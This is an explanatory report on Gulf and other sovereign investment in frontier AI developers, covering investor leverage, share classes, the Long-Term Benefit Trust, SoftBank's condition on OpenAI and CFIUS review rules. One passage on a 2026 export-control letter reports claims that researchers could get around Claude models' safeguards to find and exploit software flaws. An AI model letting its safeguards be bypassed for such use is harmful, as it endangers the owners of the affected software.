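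Investment abroad held up much better. Gulf sovereign funds committed nearly $54 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, a record (Khan, 2026, *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments*). In October the consultancy Global SWF was forecasting $136 billion for the whole year, which would be the second-highest annual total ever. Nearly half of the funds' investment went to the United States (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). Even QIA kept buying while the war cut the Qatari government's revenue (Warner and Martin, 2026, *Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*).

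The war probably made foreign shares more attractive to these states. Unlike a data centre, a stake in Anthropic is safe from Iranian strikes, and since Anthropic's listing, a government short of cash can sell its shares on the market. A long war could have the opposite effect if the funds had to spend more at home. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) describes a trend towards more domestic spending.

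The war also weakened the theory that investment buys protection, since the United States failed to shield its Gulf partners from Iranian attacks. But the Gulf states have not given up on the relationship. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies when Anthropic listed in November.

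### When a minority investor has leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman described a more general form of Amodei's worry about soft power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that Nazi Germany gained influence over the small countries of south-eastern Europe by trading with them, because it had the power to interrupt commercial or financial relations. In 1938, for example, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria bought only about 1% of Germany's. Stopping trade would have hurt both countries, but Bulgaria far more, and Germany could benefit from that imbalance without making a threat.

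In Hirschman's account, a country depends more on a partner the more it gains from the relationship and the slower and more painful it would be to replace that partner. By the same logic, a company that raises money in rounds depends more on an investor when the investor would supply much of the next round, few others would supply that money, and a delay would do the company serious harm. The size of the investor's existing stake matters much less.

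Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer, needs $20 billion this year. Its sovereign fund investor, which has no votes, offers to invest if Tamarack opens a data centre in the fund's home country. If the fund offers $1 billion and other investors want $30 billion of shares, Tamarack can refuse and lose almost nothing. Now suppose the fund offers $8 billion and everyone else offers $12 billion. Without the fund, Tamarack needs six months to find the missing $8 billion and loses $500 million of business in each month of delay. It also has to sell the replacement shares at a 10% lower price, so to raise the $8 billion it gives up shares that would have been worth $8.9 billion at the original price.

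Refusing the fund would cost Tamarack $3 billion in lost business and $0.9 billion in cheaper shares. The company would therefore be tempted to accept any condition that cost it less than $3.9 billion, even though the fund has no votes either way.

| Developer | Gulf share of a recent round | Other sources of money | Cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX perhaps 3% or less of $30 billion | Stock market, cloud companies, venture firms | Low: $131 billion on hand before its listing |
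| OpenAI | Undisclosed, probably well under a third of $122 billion | SoftBank, Amazon, Microsoft | Probably high |
| xAI | Humain 15% of $20 billion, with more from MGX and QIA | SpaceX and the stock market | Lower since it joined SpaceX |

Anthropic looks like Tamarack in the easy case, because it has plenty of cash and can sell new shares to the public. MGX may depend more on Anthropic than Anthropic does on MGX. MGX's stake is worth over a fifth of its target for total assets, while Anthropic got only a few percent of its money from MGX. The comparison with Bulgaria is loose because Anthropic cannot take the shares back, but MGX would still lose by damaging the company.

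OpenAI is in a less comfortable position because it has promised to rent data centres on a scale that it can pay for only by continuing to raise money. Phenomenal World cites reports that Altman had sought $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026. Fifty billion dollars would have been 41% of the $122 billion round. The Gulf funds' actual share must have been much smaller, because SoftBank committed $30 billion and Amazon up to $50 billion. If Amazon's full commitment was part of the round, about a third was left for all other investors. OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate UAE, so it could lose computing power as well as capital if it quarrelled with Abu Dhabi.

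These answers could change quickly in a downturn. If many of Anthropic's customers left, it would still have to pay for much of the computing it has ordered. If other investors also became unwilling to invest, a state with cash to spare could ask for much more in return for investing.

The last financial crisis offers a partly reassuring precedent. In November 2007 the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund, put $7.5 billion into Citigroup, an American bank that was losing heavily on mortgages. The fund used its strong position to get a better price rather than control. It asked for 11% a year until the investment turned into shares, and accepted a stake of no more than 4.9% without a board seat. Citigroup's share price then collapsed, and the fund later failed to win its money back in arbitration. An investor that also wants chips and data centres might bargain for something other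 than price.

Hirschman described another source of influence that fits the Gulf's position in Washington better. Trade creates groups in the dependent country who profit from it and press their own government to stay on good terms with the partner. Nvidia's sales to the Gulf and OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi both depend on American export licences, so both companies have reason to argue for the Gulf's interests even if no shareholder pressures them.

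### What sovereign funds have done elsewhere

Economists have studied two separate issues: whether politics affects where sovereign funds invest, and whether the companies they invest in change afterwards.

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 private equity investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. It compared funds with politicians involved in their management to funds that relied on outside managers. The funds with politicians involved were much more likely to invest at home, and tended to choose industries whose valuations then fell. Sheikh Tahnoon's role would place MGX in this group, although it invests heavily abroad. The result suggests that politicians use such funds to favour domestic industries, but it provides little evidence about whether they try to direct companies in other countries.

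Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012), in *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment*, examined how sovereign wealth funds' choice of countries related to diplomatic relations. They modelled whether a fund invested in a country separately from how much it invested. Political relations mattered mostly for whether the funds invested. Unexpectedly, the funds were more likely to invest in countries with which their own governments had weaker relations. Governments may use investment to improve poor relations, but the pattern could also reflect something else about the countries. Either way, Knill, Lee and Mauck concluded that the funds did not behave like investors concerned only with risk and return.

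*Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) examined 227 purchases of shares by sovereign funds and 47 sales. Share prices rose by about 1.5% on average when a fund announced a purchase, and fell by about 1.4% when it announced a sale. The study also found at least one later sign that the fund had monitored or influenced the company at slightly more than half of the companies, so many of these investors were less passive than they said. Other shareholders may welcome such influence, for instance if the fund's government brings the company new business.

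*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) used a larger sample and a comparison group. It compared 1,018 investments by sovereign funds in listed companies, made from 1980 to 2012, with 5,975 by private investors. Share prices rose after both, but by less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. Over the next three years, the sovereign funds' companies had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth. The gap in share-price gains was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake.

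The paper attributes the discount to political influence. The pattern with board seats supports this explanation, since a fund that merely neglected its investments should not do more harm when it holds a board seat. The paper also adjusts for differences between the companies and deals, although funds may choose weaker companies in ways the data do not capture.

All four studies use data from before 2013, and none includes a company like a frontier AI developer. Together they make it hard to believe that sovereign funds are always silent investors. Formal rights also seem to matter, since Bortolotti and colleagues found the biggest effects where funds had board seats or larger stakes. The Gulf funds' known stakes in Anthropic and xAI are small.

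### The record at AI companies

Researchers can't yet repeat such studies for frontier developers because there are too few companies, most of the investments are less than three years old, and the terms are largely secret. The remaining evidence is individual cases, and in each of them the company had other reasons for what it did.

xAI gained Gulf investment and Gulf business at the same time. Humain became a shareholder, and Phenomenal World reports that xAI will soon train its own models in Saudi Arabia. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and OpenAI joined Stargate UAE the following year. In both cases, the investor may have used its money to win favours. But both developers were short of electricity and computing power, which the Gulf could supply, and American companies without prominent Gulf shareholders, including Amazon, have also built data centres there.

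Anthropic is a better test, because Amodei wrote down in advance what he would refuse. If Anthropic built a data centre in the Gulf, stopped enforcing its rules against an Emirati surveillance agency, or dropped its support for limits on chip exports, that would be a change to explain. The Intercept had good reason to look for such a concession but did not report one. It judged that the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited. The closest it came was finding internet records suggesting that staff at G42 and MGX can use Claude, which Amodei's memo would allow.

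Anthropic's policy paper doesn't mention Abu Dhabi, which could be a sign of soft power or could reflect the paper's focus on China. A company that wants to keep an investor happy may drop an idea before anyone proposes it, leaving no vote or letter as evidence. Internal messages about decisions that affect the Gulf would be better evidence, but Amodei's memo is the only substantial one that has become public.

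## What say do foreign investors get in how an AI company is run?

Foreign investors have very little say through their votes. The founders and a trust choose every director at Anthropic, a nonprofit foundation chooses them at OpenAI, and Elon Musk chooses them at SpaceX. No public record shows a foreign state's nominee on any of these boards. An investor can still influence a company by attaching conditions to money the company needs, as SoftBank did at OpenAI in 2025. Some suppliers also have contracts that give them more power than their shares do.

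### The rights an investor can negotiate

While a company is private, its investors can negotiate for rights beyond a vote. Many American start-ups use template contracts from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. These templates put some rights in the company's charter and others in an investors' rights agreement, which is usually confidential.

| Right | What the holder can do | After a stock market listing |
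|---|---|---|
| Votes | Help elect directors and approve mergers | Continue, if the shares carry votes |
| Board seat | Choose a director, who votes on the chief executive, budget and large deals | Usually ends, though the director may stay |
| Board observer | Send someone to board meetings who can speak but not vote | Usually ends |
| Veto | Block decisions on an agreed list, such as a sale of the company | Usually ends |
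| Information | Receive accounts and budgets, and question managers | Usually ends; public reports take its place |
| Joining later rounds | Buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage | Usually ends |

Most of these rights end when the company lists its shares, because the investors' preferred stock turns into ordinary shares and the private agreements lapse. Securities rules also discourage a listed company from sharing more information with some shareholders than with others.

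For a small shareholder, a board seat is usually the most valuable right. In 2016 Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund paid $3.5 billion for about 5% of Uber, and the fund's managing director joined the board. Directors read papers that ordinary shareholders never see, which at an AI developer could cover unreleased models, security failures and government contracts. The law requires directors to serve the company rather than the fund that chose them, but they can often pass on what they learn unless a contract forbids it.

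A board observer hears much of what the directors discuss but has no vote and none of a director's legal duties, and the company can ask observers to leave for sensitive items. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. A board seat, an observer seat or access to technical information can bring even a small foreign stake under US government review, so a foreign fund that wants a quick deal may not ask for any of them.

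A veto usually belongs to a whole class of shareholders, who use it by majority vote. MGX's part of Anthropic's February 2026 round, probably 3% or less, was far too small to block anything alone. The cloud company in the Tamarack example has its own veto, so its 4% stake gives it much more power. A veto can only stop a decision, but its holder may be able to trade consent for something else it wants.

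Information rights normally cover finances rather than technology. The template contracts let a company withhold trade secrets, so an investor with standard terms has no claim to model weights. The right to invest in later funding rounds gives no direct say in how the company is run either, but it makes an unwelcome investor's stake harder to dilute.

### Anthropic's share classes

Before its listing, Anthropic reserved one of its seven board seats for investors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out the arrangement from the company's charter. Holders of common stock elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect four. The investors' director was Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, an American venture firm. Under an earlier charter, some decisions, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval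 of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not approve those decisions on their own.

The listing replaced the investors' reserved seat with a general shareholder vote for three directors. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote. The public's Class A shares carry one vote each and together make up the other 49.9%, however many exist. The trust elects the other four directors with its Class T share. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote in either election. Anthropic (2026) also sold 313 million Class N shares to seven technology companies alongside the listing.

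Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a sovereign fund that owns 2% of them has about 1% of that vote. Singapore's GIC is probably close to this. Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares, and Amazon and Google hold 28% of them as Class N, which leaves at most 9.6 billion Class A shares. GIC's roughly 180 million shares would be about 2% of those, if all of them are Class A. Its stake, worth $15 billion at the offering price, would then carry about 1% of the general vote.

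That 1% has no effect on the trust's election of four of the board's seven directors. In elections for the other three, the founders' Class F share outvotes all Class A holders combined. The founders also own enough Class A shares to bring their total to about 59% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the prospectus's warning that buyers of Class A generally cannot affect any shareholder vote.

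The founders could lose their voting majority in two ways. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days.

| Situation | Weight of a fund with 2% of Class A | Who decides the three general seats | Who decides the other four |
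|---|---|---|---|
| Most founders agree | 1% | Founders | Trust |
| Founders deadlocked | 2% in effect | Class A holders | Trust |
| Class F share gone | 2% | Class A holders | Trust |

A fund with 2% could then decide a close vote, but it would still need support from many other shareholders to win a board seat. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so outsiders could replace only about a third of the board in any one year.

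Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a sale can create new votes. A foreign fund that bought Amazon's entire 14.6% stake in Anthropic would get about 17% of the enlarged Class A, or 8% of the general vote. At the offering price, those shares would have cost $161 billion.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is the main obstacle to any shareholder who wants to control Anthropic's board. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington.

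Investors have no vote on who becomes a trustee. Zinner reports that the existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote and can renew one another's one-year terms indefinitely. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power is mostly indirect. They could not forbid a data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, but they could replace directors who supported it.

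The charter that loops examined before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before some major steps, including any transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trustees would therefore have known in advance about a foreign takeover or a deal that gave such a model to a foreign investor.

The founders and staff threaten the trust's independence more than foreign shareholders such as those from Abu Dhabi and Singapore, who cannot easily exploit the limits on the trust's power. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights.

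### OpenAI and SpaceX

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). That power does not depend on how many shares the foundation owns. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI but, like a fund with 2%, cannot elect any directors.

The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release. However, many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board, so the same people often have to both supervise the business and help it raise money. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

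Elon Musk alone controls SpaceX. The terms SpaceX filed in early June 2026, shortly before it listed, gave Class B shares ten votes each and the public's Class A shares one. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter of protest from a group of large American investors, puts Musk's voting power at 85.1% before the listing and 88.4% after it. Class B holders, voting as a separate class, also elect 51% of the directors for as long as one Class B share exists.

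If Musk owned all the Class B shares and no Class A shares, his 85.1% of the votes would mean that he owned about 36% of the company, leaving everyone else with 64% of the shares but 14.9% of the votes. On that basis, the estimated 0.25% of SpaceX owned by Saudi Arabia's Humain would carry about 0.06% of the votes.

Small shareholders in SpaceX also have little power to sue or to put proposals to a vote. Under the June terms, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3%, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder needs 3% of the voting shares and must seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes, who have to include Musk. Anthropic's shareholders have an easier route to one kind of lawsuit because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.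 Delaware law lets anyone with $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind sue to enforce that duty.

### SoftBank's condition on OpenAI

SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI is the strongest evidence that a foreign investor can influence a frontier developer without controlling votes. SoftBank announced on April 1 that it would invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. It planned to supply $30 billion itself and have other investors supply the other $10 billion. An initial $10 billion was due in April and the rest of the investment in December.

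SoftBank attached a condition to the later payment. If OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by December 31, 2025, SoftBank could cut the total from $40 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI could not easily have replaced the missing $20 billion from its own business, since its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. SoftBank owned only about 1 percent of OpenAI when it set this condition, having reportedly bought about $2 billion of shares in late 2024.

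The condition concerned how the whole company was organised. OpenAI's old structure capped the profits that investors could earn and put the business under a nonprofit. The new structure would give investors ordinary shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, two months before the deadline, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment in December, which brought its stake to about 11%.

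SoftBank got the restructuring it had asked for, but its money was only part of the reason. In December 2024, three months before the SoftBank deal, OpenAI had already announced a restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, and SoftBank invested anyway. SoftBank's condition probably made OpenAI restructure faster, while the American officials had more influence over who controls the company today.

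Abu Dhabi's MGX had a similar right before SoftBank set its condition. It took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024, whose investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. American investors in the round had the same right and also wanted the conversion. It would be more worrying if a state-backed fund made its investment depend on something other investors did not want, such as a data centre in its own country, but no such condition is public.

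### How much power comes without votes?

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* concludes that the founders and the trust hold the power at Anthropic, however much stock anyone else buys. That is right about formal decisions, since Abu Dhabi and Singapore cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, choose its directors or force a sale of the company.

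But the people with formal power do not always get their way. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Investors could not vote to overturn the decision, but they applied heavy pressure, and the staff revolted. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff, so they probably mattered more than the investors. Microsoft made their threat to leave believable by offering them jobs, and it already supplied OpenAI's computing power. An investor with only money to offer would have had much less influence. A Gulf fund could not have made the same offer work, since few of OpenAI's researchers would have moved to Abu Dhabi at short notice.

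Companies that supply both money and computing are therefore in the best position to put pressure on a developer. Several of Anthropic's suppliers have tied their funding to their own products or to targets:

- In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Its contract also caps its stake at 15%.
- Amazon offers credit that becomes available as it delivers computing to Anthropic. The facility expires thirty months after the listing, in May 2029, going by the terms in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
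- The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It bought half of that at the listing.

Other contracts set out what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The conditions seem more likely to affect which chips the company uses than how it trains Claude or which governments it serves. Anthropic can also currently afford to pay. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from September 30, 2026, and it expected to keep $117 billion from the share sales in November.

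Nearly all of these suppliers are American, which weakens the argument that contracts let foreign states get around the voting rules. OpenAI and xAI are more exposed to foreign pressure than Anthropic because they have agreed to use data centres in the Gulf. If a developer depends on computers in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia, the local government could interfere with their power supply or permits even if it owned no shares. A country that hosts a large part of a developer's computing probably has more leverage than one that owns 2% of its stock.

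Informal access is harder to judge. A large shareholder can usually get a meeting with the chief executive, and an investor that may fund later rounds has the "soft power" that Amodei described. But MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he could meet the heads of American technology companies without owning any of their stock.

Founder control may make private persuasion easier, because a foreign government has fewer people to win over. At SpaceX it would need to convince only Musk, who can replace any director who objects. SpaceX also planned to use an exemption from the rule that most directors of a listed company must be independent. Anthropic's founders would have to persuade a board on which the trust elects the majority to accept a controversial deal. Anthropic therefore looks better protected than SpaceX against this kind of influence, although foreign funds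 have almost no voting power at either company.

OpenAI is the hardest of the three to assess because it is still private. Its investors may have side letters (private agreements between a company and one investor), which could give MGX or SoftBank rights to information or consultation that aren't public. Anthropic and SpaceX had to disclose their charters and most important contracts to go public, so undisclosed rights of this kind are less likely there.

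## When can the US government review a foreign stake in an AI company?

The US government can review any foreign stake that gives the investor control of an American company. It can also review a smaller stake in a sensitive business if the investor gets a board role, technical information or a say in certain decisions. A small stake that carries only voting rights is usually not subject to review, even when the buyer is a foreign state. Investors seldom have to report a deal in advance. The law keeps filings confidential, so the public rarely learns which AI investments the government has examined.

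### How CFIUS got its powers

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing their new wealth in the United States. The committee could study foreign investments but not stop them. In 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American companies that supplied the military, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which wrote the review process into law and let the President block a deal.

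In 2006 CFIUS cleared Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to run operations at six American ports. Congress objected so strongly that the company agreed to sell those operations. A 2007 law then gave CFIUS a statutory basis, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The earlier laws covered only deals that gave a foreign investor control of a company, so the investor could buy a few percent of a start-up, join its board and learn about its technology without any review. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended reviews to some of these smaller stakes and made some filings compulsory. Foreign states own only small percentages of the American frontier developers, so FIRRMA matters more for these stakes than the older laws do.

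### The legal test

CFIUS has authority only if the investor is a "foreign person", which means a foreign citizen, government or company, or any business that one of these controls. A sovereign fund counts, and so does a US-registered company that foreigners control. In January 2026, President Trump blocked the purchase of a chip business by HieFo, a Delaware corporation controlled by Chinese citizens, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

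The next step is to ask whether the investor gets control, for which there is no minimum percentage. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of its regulations, defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. Important matters include selling major assets, closing a research site, dismissing senior managers and setting the rules for confidential technical information. The regulation gives several examples:

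- A foreign fund with 7% of the votes and the right to end major contracts has control.
- So does an investor with 9% and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives.
- An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and standard minority protections does not.
- Nor does an investor with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

The standard protections include the right to buy into later rounds and a veto over selling all of the company's assets, but not a veto over mergers. In the Tamarack example, the foreign cloud company with 4% can veto any sale of the business, including a merger, so CFIUS might well decide that the cloud company has control. CFIUS also considers whether several investors act together or belong to the same state.

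If a foreign investor buys 10% or less of a company's votes purely as a passive investment, CFIUS does not treat the purchase as giving control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.223 Solely for the purpose of passive investment* (2011), the investor must also have no plan to exercise control and do nothing inconsistent with being passive.

If a foreign investor would not gain control of a company, CFIUS can review the investment only if the company is a "TID US business" (technology, infrastructure and data). Such a company makes or develops a critical technology, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on Americans, according to the definition reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site. An official example of the last type is a credit agency with reports on more than a million people. A frontier developer with a popular chatbot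 probably qualifies through its data, because so many users tell the chatbot about their health. SpaceX qualifies through its technology, regardless of the status of its AI models, because rockets are on the US munitions list.

Finally, the investor must get at least one of three things, listed in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

- access to important technical information that is not public
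- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, other than by voting its shares

A stake that passes this test is a "covered investment", and CFIUS can review it however small it is.

Foreign investors in an American-run fund often fall outside the test. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* even lets a foreign limited partner sit on the fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment, provided that an American general partner runs the fund alone and the foreign partner has no control over its investments and no access to the companies' technical secrets. A Gulf state could therefore put a large sum into an American venture fund that owns shares in a frontier developer, and CFIUS would have no grounds to review it, though the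 exemption would not apply if the fund were managed from Abu Dhabi.

The rules mainly cover rights that come with shares, so they mostly miss the "soft power" that Amodei described. CFIUS also has no general authority over a developer renting computers in the Gulf, because no one acquires part of an American business. Export controls on chips are the main US check on such deals.

### When investors have to file

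Most filings are voluntary. CFIUS requires a filing in two situations, both involving a TID US business, and the parties must then file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

Under one rule, a filing is compulsory if a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in an investor that acquires at least 25% of the votes in the American company. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* explains how to count a state's indirect ownership. Suppose a state owns 75% of company B, which owns 51% of the investor, company A. B is A's parent, so B counts as owning all of A, and the state's interest in A is 75%. If B owns only 49% of A, the state's interest is 49% of 75%, or 36.75%, which is too low to require a filing under this rule. If a general partner runs the investor, only the state's share of the general partner counts.

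No foreign state is known to own close to 25% of an American frontier developer. The 25% threshold also applies to voting rights rather than money invested, so even Tamarack's sovereign fund, which owns 30% of the company but has no votes, would not reach it.

The other rule depends on export controls and sets no minimum stake. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing if the investor gets control or makes a covered investment, and the American company has a critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to that investor. The licence test also applies to the investor's large shareholders. In one official example, exports to the buyer's country need no licence, but the buyer must file because a citizen of a country where exports do need one owns 25% of it. Before a change announced in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the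 United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), this rule depended on which industry used the technology.

### Two purchases of 3%

Suppose another sovereign fund, wholly owned by a foreign state, buys 3% of Tamarack's ordinary voting shares with no further rights. A year later it buys another 3% and also gets a board observer and regular technical briefings. Tamarack runs a chatbot and stores health information on several million Americans.

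| Question | 3% with votes only | A further 3% with an observer and briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fund a foreign person? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it get control? | No | No |
| Is Tamarack a TID US business? | Yes, because of its data | Yes, because of its data |
| Is this a covered investment? | No | Yes |
| Must the fund file? | No | Only if Tamarack has a critical technology that needs a licence for the fund's country |
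| Can CFIUS review the deal? | No, if the fund really is passive | Yes |

The observer seat is enough to make the second purchase a covered investment, but the briefings alone might not be. Under the definition on FindLaw, technical information must concern critical infrastructure or be necessary to make a critical technology. Telling an investor that a prototype is finished does not count. If Tamarack's models are not a critical technology, even a detailed lesson in how to train them might not bring the deal under review, even though the law is meant to stop technology leaking through small stakes.

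The fund could not avoid the rules by buying shares first and asking for the observer seat later, because a change in an existing investor's rights can be a covered investment. Splitting the deal this way also makes it unclear when the deal is complete, and so when a compulsory filing is due. A fund that already plans to ask for the observer seat can avoid this uncertainty by filing 30 days before it receives any shares.

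### Are AI models a "critical technology"?

The CFIUS rules have no category for AI. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* uses other lists, which cover weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and some commercial goods under export control. It also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A model is a critical technology only if it appears on one of these lists.

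In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. It is therefore unclear whether these weights count as a critical technology. The rule controlled them for reasons of regional stability, which is one of the grounds that CFIUS recognises. If the entry is still formally on the Commerce Department's list, some weights may be a critical technology even though nobody enforces the control, and a cautious investor might file with CFIUS for that reason alone.

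On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

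Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for the letter:

- *Emerging technology.* The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- *Military intelligence.* Export regulations let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

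Both were open to challenge. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Commerce had also said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, which made the order's reasoning harder to assess.

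The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter's wording is broader than the partial reversal S&P Global describes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic also said that Commerce had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

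For those 18 days, the two models may have been a critical technology. The letter relied on section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (section 4817 in the *United States Code*), which the CFIUS definition also mentions. If they were, a foreign fund that agreed in mid-June to buy Anthropic shares with an observer seat would have had to file with CFIUS. The argument against this reading is that an unpublished letter to one company is a weak basis for a duty that falls on investors too. Mayer Brown also notes that the letter did not identify which controlled item the models were needed to develop, produce or use, as the legal definition of "technology" seems to require.

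The order probably made no difference to Anthropic's known share sales. The duty to file generally depends on whether something was a critical technology when the parties signed a binding agreement, so a control imposed later does not create one. Anthropic announced its last private round in May, before the letter, and went public in November, long after Lutnick had withdrawn it.

The withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose the order. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a general control for models above a stated technical threshold, which would give CFIUS and investors a clearer rule. The White House plans to consult Congress about expanding CFIUS's authority over critical technology, according to Covington's (2026) summary of its August 2026 science and technology strategy.

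### How a review works

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose members are nine departments and White House offices. The committee considers whether the investor might do harm, what weakness the investment would expose and how serious the consequences would be. It also looks at investors that buy into several companies in the same sector. Abu Dhabi's MGX fits that description because it holds shares in three rival frontier developers.

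The parties can start with a short form, called a declaration, or a full notice:

1. *Declaration.* CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review or say that it cannot reach a decision.
2. *Review.* A full notice starts a 45-day review.
3. *Investigation.* CFIUS can take another 45 days if it still has concerns, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control normally goes to this stage.
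4. *Presidential decision.* If CFIUS refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide.

The legal maximum is 120 days from the start of the review. In practice it can take longer, because companies that need more time can withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the clock. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report that almost a quarter of notice reviews since 2022 have run past 90 days and ended in a new filing. The clock also stops during government shutdowns. Paul, Weiss advise some investors, including those owned by foreign governments, to consider skipping the declaration, because they could spend a month on it only to be told to file a notice.

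Clearance gives the parties a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not normally reopen the case. A deal within CFIUS's authority that nobody files remains open to review indefinitely. In 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese firm Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video equipment that it had bought in 2020. The Justice Department sued to enforce that order in February 2026, the first lawsuit of its kind.

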